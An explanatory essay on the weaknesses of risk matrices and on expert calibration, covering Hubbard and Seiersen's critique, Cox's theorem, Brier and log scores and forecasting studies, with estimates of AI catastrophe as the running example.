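# Risk matrices, calibration training and expert estimates of AI catastrophe

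## The argument against risk matrices and the terms it uses

A risk matrix is a grid that organisations use to sort risks, with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a priority, usually shown as a colour. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a disaster caused by AI at 3% over the next five years. The organisation that asked for the estimate places this in the third of its five likelihood bands, gives the disaster the highest of its five severity scores, and files the risk as "likelihood 3, severity 5, red". A manager who opens the risk register later sees two scores and a colour, and may never learn that the expert's figure was 3%.

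Douglas Hubbard, a consultant on measurement and decision analysis, and Richard Seiersen, a cybersecurity specialist, want organisations to stop using risk matrices. In *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (second edition, 2023; first published 2016), they argue that experts should train themselves to state probabilities and that organisations should calculate with those numbers directly. They write about computer security, but governments and companies use risk matrices for many other risks too. The argument matters especially for an AI catastrophe, meaning very large harm caused by AI, because there are no past cases to count and the estimate has to come largely from expert judgement.

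### Building and reading a matrix

*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) describes how officials place national risks on a five-by-five grid of likelihood and impact. They start from a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then estimate the chance of that scenario within two years for malicious acts, such as cyber attacks, and within five years for everything else. A chance below 0.2% scores 1, 0.2–1% scores 2, 1–5% scores 3, 5–25% scores 4, and anything above 25% scores 5. Officials score impact separately from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), based on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, such as human welfare and the economy. The government gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen a 4 for likelihood and a 5 for impact.

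Much of the grid's appeal is that it is simple to read. Risks near the corner where both scores are high come first. Staffordshire Prepared, an emergency planning group in one English county, uses the same likelihood bands in its *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) and sorts the cells into four ratings, from low to critical. The Cabinet Office says in *Risk assessment methodology* that the common 1–5 scale allows like-for-like comparison between malicious and non-malicious risks and helps people to visualise them.

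The 3% disaster would score 3 for likelihood on the British scale, but the UK does not plot AI this way. It classes the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that it assesses by a separate method. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026) told Parliament that the government also has a dedicated register of AI risks, which includes scenarios of losing control of AI.

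The scores on both axes form ordinal scales, which give the order of their levels but not the distances between them. ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and security, illustrates the definition with the common 1-to-5 ratings of an organisation's maturity. In the British likelihood bands, the probabilities for a score of 4 (5–25%) are 25 times as high as those for a score of 2 (0.2–1%), although the score is only twice as high.

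Many organisations nevertheless multiply the two scores to get a single number. The AI disaster would then score 3 × 5 = 15, the same as a moderate harm with a better than one-in-four chance (5 × 3). Jack Jones, who created a quantitative method for cyber risk called FAIR, considers simple ordinal ratings acceptable but objects, in the FAIR Institute's *Jack Jones on the Problem with "Risk Scores"*, to multiplying them. Hubbard and Seiersen reject the ratings too.

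### Judging a stated probability

Calibration is one standard for judging whether a matrix or a training course makes estimates better or worse. It is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Doug Samuelson writes in *Reducing cybersecurity risk* (2016), an article on Hubbard and Seiersen's book, that what calibrated experts call 90% probable happens about 90% of the time. If an expert gives 20% to each of 50 events and 10 of them happen, the expert is well calibrated at that level. If 20 happen, the stated probabilities were half what they should have been.

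A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. Suppose that 20 of 100 possible events will happen. Anna gives every event 20%. Ben gives 80% to a group of 20 events, of which 16 happen, and 5% to the other 80, of which 4 happen. Both are calibrated, but only Ben has indicated which events to prepare for. Resolution is how far forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. It is measured as the squared difference between the frequency of events in each group of forecasts and the overall frequency of 20%, averaged over all the events. Ben's resolution is (20 × 0.60² + 80 × 0.15²) / 100 = 0.09, and Anna's is zero.

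The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all forecasts. Lower scores are better. Anna scores (20 × 0.8² + 80 × 0.2²) / 100 = 0.16, and Ben scores 0.07. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the gap of 0.09 equals Ben's resolution.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms it is zero for a perfect forecast and falls without limit as the forecaster becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The difference from the Brier score hardly shows for everyday probabilities but becomes very large near zero, which is where many estimates of catastrophe lie. Compare an expert who gives a disaster 3% with one who gives it 0.01%, or one in ten thousand:

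| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.941 | 0.0009 | −3.51 | −0.0305 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 0.00000001 | −9.21 | −0.0001 |

If the disaster happens, the two experts receive almost equally bad Brier scores, but the second receives a far worse log score. If it does not happen, the lower figure scores slightly better on both measures, so one five-year period without a disaster provides very little evidence about which expert was nearer the truth. Measuring calibration and resolution requires a series of forecasts with known outcomes.

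### The steps of Hubbard and Seiersen's argument

Hubbard and Seiersen wrote that existing methods "are a failure" and "do not work". Steve Winterfeld quoted the passage in his review of the first edition of their book for the Cybersecurity Canon, a list of recommended books. Richard Austin (2016), in *Cipher Book Review, Issue E134*, recommended the book warmly but found some of the presentation "frankly polemical". Hubbard and Seiersen make five claims, each of which needs separate support.

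The argument starts with the known errors of unaided experts. In *Calibrated Estimates*, a chapter of the second edition, Hubbard and Seiersen write that "most people are bad at assigning probabilities". The usual fault is overconfidence, which means being right less often than one's stated confidence implies. Hubbard (2024), in *The Failure of Risk Management and How to Fix It*, a set of conference slides, reports that almost everyone is overconfident on the first test his firm gives them. Work experience does not reliably correct this. People learn from experience when feedback is consistent, fast and unambiguous, and most fields of risk management do not provide such feedback.

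Putting a judgement on a scale does not remove its error. An expert who answers "medium" or "2" has still judged how likely the event is, using the same memory and evidence as an expert who answers 3%. *Calibrated Estimates* describes cybersecurity experts who willingly assign a "2" but doubt that anyone can validly state a subjective probability. Hubbard and Seiersen are surely right that this is inconsistent. A shortage of data weakens the "2" as much as the 3%. The score makes the weakness harder to see, because no one can later check a "2" against a frequency unless the organisation has defined what frequency it stands for. The British register specifies this, but many simpler matrices do not.

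Their third claim is that scales and matrices make matters worse. According to the passage in Winterfeld's review, there is evidence that these methods "add noise and error to the judgment process". One error is range compression, or giving the same rating to risks of very different sizes. Another comes from how people use the scale. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) reports Hubbard's finding that 75% of responses on a five-point scale are a 3 or a 4, so much of the scale goes almost unused.

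How bad this is depends on the risks. Hubbard (2020), in *The Failure of Risk Management*, calls his chapter on scoring methods and matrices "Worse Than Useless". In 2008, the risk analyst Tony Cox had made a narrower claim, that matrices "can be" worse than useless for risks whose frequencies and severities are negatively correlated, meaning that the more harmful events are rarer. Hubbard's chapter title drops this condition, though many real portfolios of risk meet it.

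Hubbard and Seiersen next claim that quantitative methods perform measurably better than risk matrices. They propose a replacement for each part of the matrix, and *Risk Matrices, Lie Factors, Misconceptions, and Other Obstacles to Measuring Risk*, another chapter of the second edition, describes the new method as simple enough for anyone with the technical skills to work in cybersecurity. The expert gives a probability instead of a likelihood score, and estimates the size of the loss instead of giving a severity score. A computer then simulates many possible years by drawing random outcomes from those estimates, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. This produces results such as Hubbard's example of a 16% probability of losing more than $10 million to security incidents next year. An organisation can compare that figure with the cost of a defence, which it cannot do with a red cell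 in a matrix.

*Analysis Placebos*, a 2009 article by Hubbard and Samuelson published by INFORMS, uses a distinction from the decision scientist Robert Clemen. A method is "weakly effective" if its users like it and "strongly effective" if it improves outcomes such as accident rates or returns. The article describes a 2007 experiment in which teams chose applicants for college admission and the researchers already knew the best choices. Teams that used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a popular technique for weighing options, chose no better than the others but were more satisfied with the result. Hubbard and Samuelson compared this to a placebo. Hubbard and Seiersen later applied the idea to risk matrices, although the experiment did not test a matrix.

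As evidence for quantitative methods, Hubbard and Samuelson pointed to NASA. Over more than a hundred missions, simulations and historical models forecast costs, schedules and failure risks better than project scientists and engineers, who used a softer ordinal scoring method. This result supports the NASA analysts' approach as a whole. They broke each problem into parts, used calibrated estimates and drew on past missions, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from dropping the scores. It also measures forecasts, not the decisions that followed. Hubbard and Samuelson themselves quoted Clemen's remark that "virtually no research" had compared decision analysis with other techniques by strong effectiveness. The later book's phrase "overwhelming evidence" fits the research on estimates much better than the research on decisions.

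Hubbard and Seiersen's last claim is that most people "can be trained to be very good" at assigning probabilities. In calibration training, people practice stating probabilities and ranges and get feedback on how often they were right. Hubbard's firm has trained more than 2,000 people this way. The rest of the argument would be much weaker without this training, because a simulation that starts from overconfident estimates will understate the risk even if its arithmetic is correct.

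### From cybersecurity to catastrophe

Hubbard and Seiersen made this argument about cybersecurity, where many losses recur. In the opening chapter of the first edition, they cite an estimate from the insurance market Lloyd's of London that cyberattacks cost businesses $400 billion a year, and they note that attackers compromised a billion records in 2014. A security team can compare last year's estimates with this year's incidents, and it can borrow frequencies from other firms. But Samuelson points out that forecasts about insiders betraying their organisation are hard to assess, because proven cases are quite rare and take a long time to investigate.

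An AI catastrophe is a far harder case because none has happened before, so there is no past frequency to use, and a forecaster who gave it too low a probability might discover the error only when it happened. When feedback is missing, Hubbard's general answer is to look at the many studies that have measured how different methods perform on other questions. This is reasonable, but it assumes that a method which improves estimates of project costs or security breaches will also improve estimates of something unprecedented. Much of the disagreement about applying these methods to AI is over that assumption.

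The slogan "matrices do not work" combines three separate questions. The first is whether a matrix makes the forecast worse. It might, if experts pick a cell without ever forming a probability, or if the labels on the scale pull their judgement towards the middle. But if an expert has already said 3% and someone keeps that figure on file, the matrix does not make the forecast worse.

Whether the matrix makes a decision worse depends on how people use the cell each risk falls in. A board that divides its budget by the cells' colours may underfund a risk. The matrix may do very little harm if the board uses it only to choose which risks to discuss, and then asks for the underlying estimates.

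The remaining question is whether training improves the estimate entered in the matrix. Even if it does, the other two questions remain open. Suppose that training leads the expert to lower the estimated chance of the AI disaster from 4.5% to 1.5%, and that the new figure is closer to the truth. Both figures fall in the British scale's 1% to 5% band, so the organisation would still file the disaster as "likelihood 3, severity 5, red".

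## Errors in expert estimates before any scale is applied

An expert's estimate that an AI disaster has a 3% chance of happening may be wrong before anyone places it in a risk matrix. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides the sources of forecasting error into bias, noise and lack of information. Bias is a consistent tendency to estimate too high or too low. Noise is random variation unrelated to what will happen.

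They illustrate the distinction with two flips of a fair coin, which have a 25% chance of both landing heads. A forecaster who learns the result of the first flip will say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. These forecasts vary because the first flip gives real information about the outcome. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is bias. A forecaster who mistakes the result of an unrelated coin for the first flip will also say 0% or 50%, but this variation is noise.

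### Why the source of the error matters

In the earlier example of 100 events, 20 of which will happen, Anna gave every event 20% and had a Brier score of 0.16. If Carla gives every event 30%, she scores 0.17. David also scores 0.17 if he gives 10% to a random half of the events and 30% to the other half, and 10 of the 20 events that happen fall in each half.

| Expert | Original Brier score | After subtracting 10 points from every forecast | After averaging four separate judgements of each event |
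|---|---|---|---|
| Carla (bias) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| David (noise) | 0.17 | 0.18 | about 0.1625 |

Subtracting 10 points removes Carla's error but makes David's forecasts worse, because they already average 20%. Averaging repeated forecasts helps David if his errors are independent each time, but does nothing for Carla, who always says 30%. Averaging the forecasts of several people works similarly. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging improved accuracy in tournament data almost entirely by reducing noise. Ben reached 0.07 because he knew more about which events would happen. Neither remedy adds that knowledge, so neither can bring the score below 0.16.

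Satopää and colleagues estimated the size of each error using data from a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people gave probabilities for events such as Serbia becoming a candidate for EU membership. For untrained individuals, 30 days before the outcome, removing all noise would have cut the Brier score by about 50%, removing bias by 33%, and perfect information by the remaining 16%. These figures come from a statistical model, and some of the estimated noise may be systematic error that the model leaves out. They also describe questions about the next few months. For an unprecedented catastrophe, lack of information probably accounts for a much larger share of the error. Separating bias from noise in forecasts of a single event is also difficult, and arguably impossible.

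In this model, the overconfidence that psychologists usually call a bias comes from random noise, which makes forecasts too extreme. For some of an expert's 99% forecasts, the evidence supported only 90% and noise pushed the figure up, so events the expert calls 99% likely happen less than 99% of the time.

### The evidence for overconfidence

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the early experiments, most of which used one of two designs. In one, people choose between two answers and state how likely their choice is to be right, from 50% to 100%. Forty members of the armed forces studying at the US Defense Intelligence School answered 50 of these questions, such as whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970. They were substantially overconfident. So were the staff of a research institute who took the same test, and British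 students who answered different questions.

In the other design, participants give a range that they are 98% sure contains an unknown quantity, such as the population of a country. Only 2% of the true values should fall outside these ranges, but 20% to 50% did in the studies the review covers.

A 1962 experiment by Stuart Oskamp is more relevant to experts than general-knowledge tests are, because it included professionals making judgments in their own field. He gave 200 personality-test profiles of male hospital patients to 21 experienced clinical psychologists, 23 trainees and 28 undergraduates, and asked them to judge whether each man was there for psychiatric or purely medical reasons. All three groups were overconfident overall. The undergraduates were the most overconfident, with 70% of their answers right and an average confidence of 78%. On the easy profiles, however, all three groups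 were underconfident, with 87% right and an average confidence of 83%.

Measured overconfidence depends so much on how hard the questions are that a quiz can exaggerate it. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn about deceptive questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, which most people get wrong with some confidence. A short test that happens to include several of these will make almost anyone look overconfident.

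Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts avoided this objection by testing people on forecasts in their own field. Mandel and Barnes (2014) summarise the results in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, reporting that the experts beat undergraduates but were overconfident, and that experience did not improve their forecasts. Even the best experts' forecasts explained only about 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the stronger statistical models did much better. Mandel and Barnes's comparison with their own data implies that the probabilities in Tetlock's study typically missed the observed frequencies by about 17 percentage points.

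### Weather forecasters and bridge players

Some experts do far better. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, reported on 1,951 weather predictions that he had graded by confidence. Those he considered almost certain were right 98.5% of the time, and even those he marked as doubtful were right 78.7% of the time. The US Weather Bureau later collected a much larger set of rain forecasts, from April 1967 to March 1968. Their stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of only 3 percentage points for the period immediately after each forecast, and 5 for the most distant period.

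In 1951, eight professional weather forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain that were too high across most of the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that the forecasters may have been hedging, because people complain less about carrying an umbrella on a dry day than about getting wet without one. The meteorologist Allan Murphy credited the Bureau's later, better results partly to forecasters' years of experience with probabilities.

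Gideon Keren found in 1987 that experienced bridge players were very well calibrated. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, group them with meteorologists and racetrack bettors, and point out that all three get timely feedback. A bridge pair bids to win a certain number of tricks and learns within minutes whether it succeeded. Someone who forecasts a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and can check hundreds of forecasts against outcomes each year.

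The feedback also has to be clear. Forecasters in Hartford, Connecticut, made about 6,000 rain forecasts in one year without a firm rule on whether less than a hundredth of an inch counted as rain. Their probabilities appeared too high, too low or about right, depending on how the researchers treated these traces and whether the forecast covered six hours or twelve. A forecast of "serious harm from AI" would be much harder to score.

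Feedback can mislead even when it arrives quickly. Mandel and Barnes give the example of doctors, who are unlikely to question an overconfident forecast if the patient recovers. The treatment may have changed the outcome. Similarly, if a warning about an AI system leads its developer to fix it, the absence of a disaster is weak evidence about whether the warning was accurate.

Feedback also matters for a theoretical reason. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that forecasters who do not learn the outcomes should generally expect to be well calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. Ten forecasts about AI may all rest on one assumption about how quickly the technology will improve. If that assumption is wrong, all ten can be wrong in the same direction, and a forecaster who sees no outcomes cannot use the early ones to correct later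 forecasts.

### Underconfident intelligence analysts

Mandel and Barnes found underconfidence in real government forecasts. They examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made from 2005 to 2011. Internal versions of the analysts' reports gave each forecast a number out of ten, and outside experts checked what had happened. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases and explained 76% of the variation in outcomes. On average, the analysts expressed about 8 percentage points less certainty than their record justified.

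Easy questions do not explain these results well. Underconfidence was greater on the harder forecasts, whereas laboratory studies usually find more overconfidence on hard questions. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2018) studied another set of intelligence reports and converted words such as "likely" into numbers. The 2,013 forecasts they could score were again well calibrated and underconfident, and Mandel and Barnes found no evidence that easy topics were the main reason for the good results.

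Their preferred explanation is accountability. Tetlock's experts knew that he would analyse their answers anonymously and in bulk. The Canadian analysts had to defend each assessment to their managers, and sceptical officials would then read it. This gave them good reason to avoid overstatement, particularly when the stakes were high, and they were more underconfident on forecasts that mattered more for policy. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not vary accountability. Review by managers, and often by colleagues, could also have improved the forecasts without making anyone afraid of blame. The analysts achieved good calibration without systematic feedback on their accuracy, so quick feedback cannot be the only route to it.

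In a later experiment, Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts on questions about city populations, with accountability pressures largely absent. The researchers expected overconfidence. Before any training, the analysts were overconfident when they gave 90% ranges but underconfident on true-or-false questions. The format of the question therefore matters as well as the pressure on the person answering. An expert on AI risk might give too narrow a range for the number of deaths in a disaster and still be underconfident about whether it will happen.

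An organisation with enough past forecasts can correct much of its analysts' underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes moved analysts' figures towards the ends of the scale, for example from 75% to 90%, which cut the typical gap between the forecast probability and how often the events happened from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Their adjustment also moved every 10% to 0%. That worked well for ordinary political forecasts, but treating a 10% chance of catastrophe as 0% would be a terrible mistake. Mandel and Barnes advise other organisations to study their own record before making their forecasts more extreme.

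### Inconsistency and simple statistical models

Hubbard's case against unaided judgement also relies on research into inconsistency, which is noise in a single expert's judgements. For example, a security analyst might assess two systems with the same software, number of users and history of attacks. On Monday the analyst gives one system a 5% chance of a breach, and on Thursday gives the other 10%. Nothing about the systems explains the difference, which may come from the analyst's mood, the previous case, or a different detail catching the analyst's attention.

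Psychologists use the "lens model" to measure how consistently an expert judges evidence. The model represents the expert's judgements as a formula that gives a weight to each piece of evidence, and psychologists then measure how closely the expert follows it. Because the formula gives the same answer whenever the evidence is the same, it can outperform the expert whose judgements it imitates. It keeps the expert's general policy, including any bias, but removes random departures from that policy.

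Statistical models can also learn their weights from past outcomes. Mandel and Barnes cite research, going back to Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, in which statistical models outdid human experts. The rules can be simple. Oskamp taught four to some of the undergraduates in his experiment, including one to call a profile psychiatric if a particular score was 55 or higher, and told them how they were doing. Their accuracy rose from 67% to 73%, which matched both the best experts and the best statistical systems on that task.

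A model fitted to past outcomes may predict better than an expert because it weights the evidence better, so its greater accuracy does not always show that the expert was inconsistent. An expert who applied poor weights with perfect consistency would still predict less accurately. Such a model also needs past cases, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. A formula fitted to the expert's own judgments does not need such cases, but without them nobody can check whether the expert's way of weighting the evidence was any good.

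An organisation can detect inconsistency, unlike the other errors, without waiting for an outcome. It can put the same AI scenario to the same expert twice, some weeks apart, and compare the answers. If the expert says 1% and then 6%, with no relevant news in between, at least one of the figures is wrong. Disagreement between two experts is harder to interpret, because they may know different things.

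### What a matrix or practice could change

A matrix could hide some of the noise in an expert's estimates. On the British scale, an expert who wavers between 2% and 4% gets a likelihood score of 3 both times. But an expert who wavers between 4% and 6% moves from a 3 to a 4, so a matrix can also exaggerate small differences. Vague labels would add more noise, since people disagree about what "possible" means.

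An expert whose probabilities are too high will tend to choose matrix cells that are too high, so a matrix would mostly preserve the bias. It could make the bias worse if people favour certain scores whatever the risk, as Hubbard's finding that 3 and 4 are popular suggests. There is also little reason to expect categories to cure overconfidence. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) tried a procedure that put less emphasis on numbers and made people compare how much they knew about different questions. Performance was indistinguishable from that in earlier experiments, although they did not test a risk matrix.

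Placing an expert's estimate in a risk matrix adds no information about the risk, and recording 3% as "1–5%" loses some. Meeting to fill in the matrix might still help if the participants know different things.

Practice is most promising for reducing noise. In the US tournament, a tutorial on probability improved individuals' forecasts almost entirely by making them less noisy. Practice can also reduce a consistent bias, but only where outcomes reveal the direction of the bias. An expert who learns from quiz questions that his ranges are too narrow may widen his range for the damage an AI disaster would do. But he cannot learn from the quiz whether 3% is too high or too low a probability for the disaster itself, or anything about how advanced AI systems behave.

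## What a matrix does to a probability

After an expert estimates the probability and size of a loss, an organisation that uses a risk matrix replaces each number with the score for the band it falls in. The two scores determine a cell in the matrix, whose colour the designers chose in advance, and the organisation often reports only the cell.

British officials first estimate likelihood as a percentage, even for attacks, by weighing the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025). The public grid shows only the cell each risk falls in. In the UK Government's 2026 guide, a failure of the water infrastructure shares a cell with a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, so a reader cannot tell from the grid which is more likely or which would do more harm.

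Michael Krisper, an engineer at Graz University of Technology who favours quantitative methods, has catalogued what can go wrong along the way. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems in five phases:

| Phase | Problems |
|---|---|
| Choosing what to rate | Missing factors; correlated factors; irrelevant factors; non-linear effects |
| Rating each factor | Scales without distances; arbitrary numbering of levels; range compression; vague labels; neglected uncertainty; jumps at the edges of bands; human bias; human inconsistency |
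| Combining the ratings | Arithmetic that ordinal scales do not support; arbitrary formulas; one factor dominating the rest; neglected correlations |
| Ranking the risks | Arbitrary cut-offs; inconsistent colours; scores that do not move in step with the risk; ties; rank reversal; unknown confidence |
| Deciding | A false impression of benefit; slow feedback |

Only some of these problems are specific to the matrix. Krisper accepts that quantitative methods share the four problems of the first phase and slow feedback. Bias and inconsistency come from the expert and would affect a plain percentage as well. Range compression and rank reversal deserve the most attention, because they occur even when the estimates are perfect and the bands are exactly defined.

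### Range compression and rank reversal

Sorting values into bands causes range compression. On the British scale, a 1.1% chance and a 4.9% chance both score 3. The effect is usually much larger for severity, because the top band often has no upper limit. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, an article for petroleum engineers, describes a matrix whose top band starts at $20 million. A loss of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo oil well blowout cost BP, would get the same score as a loss of $20 million, although it is 2,500 times as large. If the top band for deaths starts at 1,000, an AI disaster that kills 2,000 people gets the same severity score as one that kills everybody.

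Rank reversal can occur when two risks fall on different sides of an edge. Suppose that the severity bands break at 1,000 deaths:

| Risk | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Likelihood score | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.9% | 900 | 44 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 1.1% | 1,100 | 12 | 3 | 5 |

B ends up in the higher cell, although A has more than three times as many expected deaths. A's probability is more than four times B's, but both fall in the same probability band, so the difference doesn't affect the rating. B is rated higher because its death toll falls in a higher severity band, even though the two tolls differ by only 22%.

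Cox constructed a similar case with a US military standard, and Krisper retells it. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. Another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the single 10-pound spill gets a higher severity rating. The machine that leaks less fuel per week is therefore rated a high risk, and the one that leaks more is rated a medium risk.

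Risks can reasonably be compared by more than expected deaths. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, argues that a ranking also has to reflect how the decision maker feels about the possible outcomes. A government might dread large disasters enough to put B first, but its aversion would have to be very strong for 200 extra deaths to outweigh a probability more than four times as high. The matrix puts B first whether or not the government has that aversion.

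### Cox's theorem

A better choice of colours might seem to solve the problem. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, worked out how far it can. He defined risk as probability multiplied by consequence, measured both from 0 to 1, and set three conditions for a grid in which green is the lowest priority and red the highest:

- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
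- Betweenness: a line along which probability and consequence both rise cannot pass from green to red without crossing a cell of some other colour. A tiny increase in a risk then cannot turn it from green to red.
- Consistent colouring: risks of about the same size have the same colour. No grid can achieve this throughout, so Cox requires it only for the red and green cells.

All risks of size 0.2 lie on the curve probability = 0.2 / consequence, which slopes downwards from left to right. The edges of the matrix's cells are horizontal and vertical, so a curve of equal risk cannot follow them. It cuts through cells, and each cell it cuts contains risks both larger and smaller than those on the curve.

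Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post for project managers, sets out the main steps of the proof. First, a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. Suppose that a green cell covers probabilities up to 0.5, that a red cell lies directly above it, and that both cover consequences from 0.5 to 1. A risk with probability 0.49 and consequence 0.95 is green and has size 0.47. A risk with probability 0.51 and consequence 0.55 is red and has size 0.28. The red risk is smaller than the green one, which breaks weak consistency.

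No cell in the bottom row or the left column can be red. Each contains risks close to zero, because either the probability or the consequence can be as small as one likes, so some of these risks are smaller than risks in the green corner cell.

Adding the other two conditions gives Cox's theorem. Every cell in the left column and the bottom row must be green, and no cell in the second column or second row can be red. A three-by-three grid with three colours then has only one possible pattern, with five green cells, three yellow cells and one red cell in the top right corner. A four-by-four grid also has only one, with four red cells in that corner.

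Few real matrices seem to follow these rules. The JPT article summarises a study in which Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel examined 30 oil and gas papers that recommended matrices. Most of the matrices had logically inconsistent colours. The Business Services Organisation (2026), which supports the health service in Northern Ireland, publishes a five-by-five matrix in which "low" covers only scores from 1 to 3. A rare catastrophe scores 5, so it is not green, although the theorem requires it to be.

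This departure may be sensible. Cox's consequence scale stops at 1, so it has a worst possible outcome. If the top severity band has no upper limit, the cell for the rarest catastrophes contains risks of every size. It can be neither green nor red, because some of its risks are larger than risks in the red cells and others are smaller than risks in the green cells. An expert who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely but possibly enormous would have to use this cell.

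Even the permitted patterns can rank a larger risk below a smaller one. On the three-by-three grid, a risk with probability 0.32 and consequence 0.98 is green and has size 0.31, while a risk with 0.35 on both axes is yellow and has size 0.12. The conditions guarantee only that red risks are larger than green ones. If risks are spread evenly over the grid, the chance that a random pair contains one of each is 2 × 1/9 × 5/9, or about 12%. Cox estimates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare perhaps fewer than 10% of random pairs.

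### When a matrix does worse than chance

That test is demanding, since a comparison can be uncertain and still usually be right. In a two-by-two grid with both axes cut at 0.5, the top right cell is high, the bottom left is low, and the other two are medium. If probability and consequence are independent and evenly spread, a randomly chosen medium risk is larger than a randomly chosen low one about 83% of the time. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time, so even this crude grid is informative.

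In Cox's worst case, all the risks lie on the line probability = 0.75 − consequence:

| Consequence | Probability | Size of risk | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

The low risks range from 0.125 to 0.141, and no medium risk exceeds 0.125, so every medium risk is smaller than every low one. A manager who deals with the medium risks first will be wrong every time, and would do better choosing at random.

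The result depends heavily on where the risks lie. If probability and consequence are always equal, and so rise together, the same grid puts every pair of risks from different cells in the right order. The grid can also work when the correlation is negative. If the line moves outwards to probability = 1.25 − consequence, the correlation is still perfectly negative, but the high risks now range from 0.375 to 0.391, the medium ones range from 0.25 to 0.375, and none are low. The grid again gets the order right, so Cox's qualifier "can be" is warranted.

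In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) looked for the problem in real data. They used Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996 to place 12 infections that patients can catch from blood transfusions in a matrix. Although frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, the infections in the yellow cells were all larger risks than those in the green cells. They found a reversal only after they fitted a curve to the data and generated four hypothetical risks from it. The matrix rated two of these as medium, with sizes of 0.21 and 0.5, but it rated TT virus, a common and mild infection, as low even though the curve gave it a size of 10.

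Range compression appeared even without hypothetical cases. The infections rated green ranged in size from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. These sizes are rough because the researchers assigned the severities, from 10 to 100,000, by judgement. Vatanpour and colleagues concluded that organisations should keep matrices as an aid to discussion but not let them determine decisions.

A register of AI risks would very likely show the same negative correlation, with many small incidents and few or no disasters. How badly a matrix ranked them would depend on how fast probability falls as harm grows. If disasters ten times as deadly are one-fifth as likely, the largest ones contribute the most expected deaths, and a matrix that gives rare events a low priority will rank them too low.

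### The cost to the forecast

The Brier score can show whether the bands, which worsen the ranking, also worsen the forecast. Suppose an expert gives ten events a 30% chance each, and three happen, and gives another ten a 90% chance each, and nine happen. The expert is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.15, the average of 0.21 for the first group and 0.09 for the second. If both groups fall in one band, and a reader who sees only the band uses its average of 60% for all 20 events, the score worsens to 0.24.

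The increase of 0.09 is the variance of the forecasts within the band, meaning their average squared distance from the band's average. Each forecast was 0.3 away from 60%, and 0.3² is 0.09. To see why this holds in general, write *f* for a forecast, *o* for the outcome (1 or 0) and *m* for the average forecast in the band. The original error, *f* − *o*, is the sum of *f* − *m* and *m* − *o*. Squaring this sum, averaging over the band and rearranging gives:

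change in Brier score = 2 × covariance of *f* and *o* − variance of *f*

The covariance measures how much forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together. For calibrated forecasts it equals the variance of the forecasts, because events with a forecast 10 percentage points higher happen 10 percentage points more often. The change is then twice the variance minus the variance, so the loss equals the variance.

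*Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, by Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, derives an equivalent result for weather forecasting and applies it to 4,928 forecasts of whether parts of the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than usual. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19, and sorting them into a few bands made the score up to 25% worse.

A calibration check would not reveal the loss. In the example with 20 events, 12 happen, so 60% is perfectly calibrated and all of the loss is in resolution. *Calibeating*, a paper on forecasting theory, describes an extreme case in which it rains every other day and a forecaster says 100% for each rainy day and 0% for each dry one. Replacing both forecasts with 50% would keep them calibrated but worsen the Brier score from a perfect 0 to 0.25.

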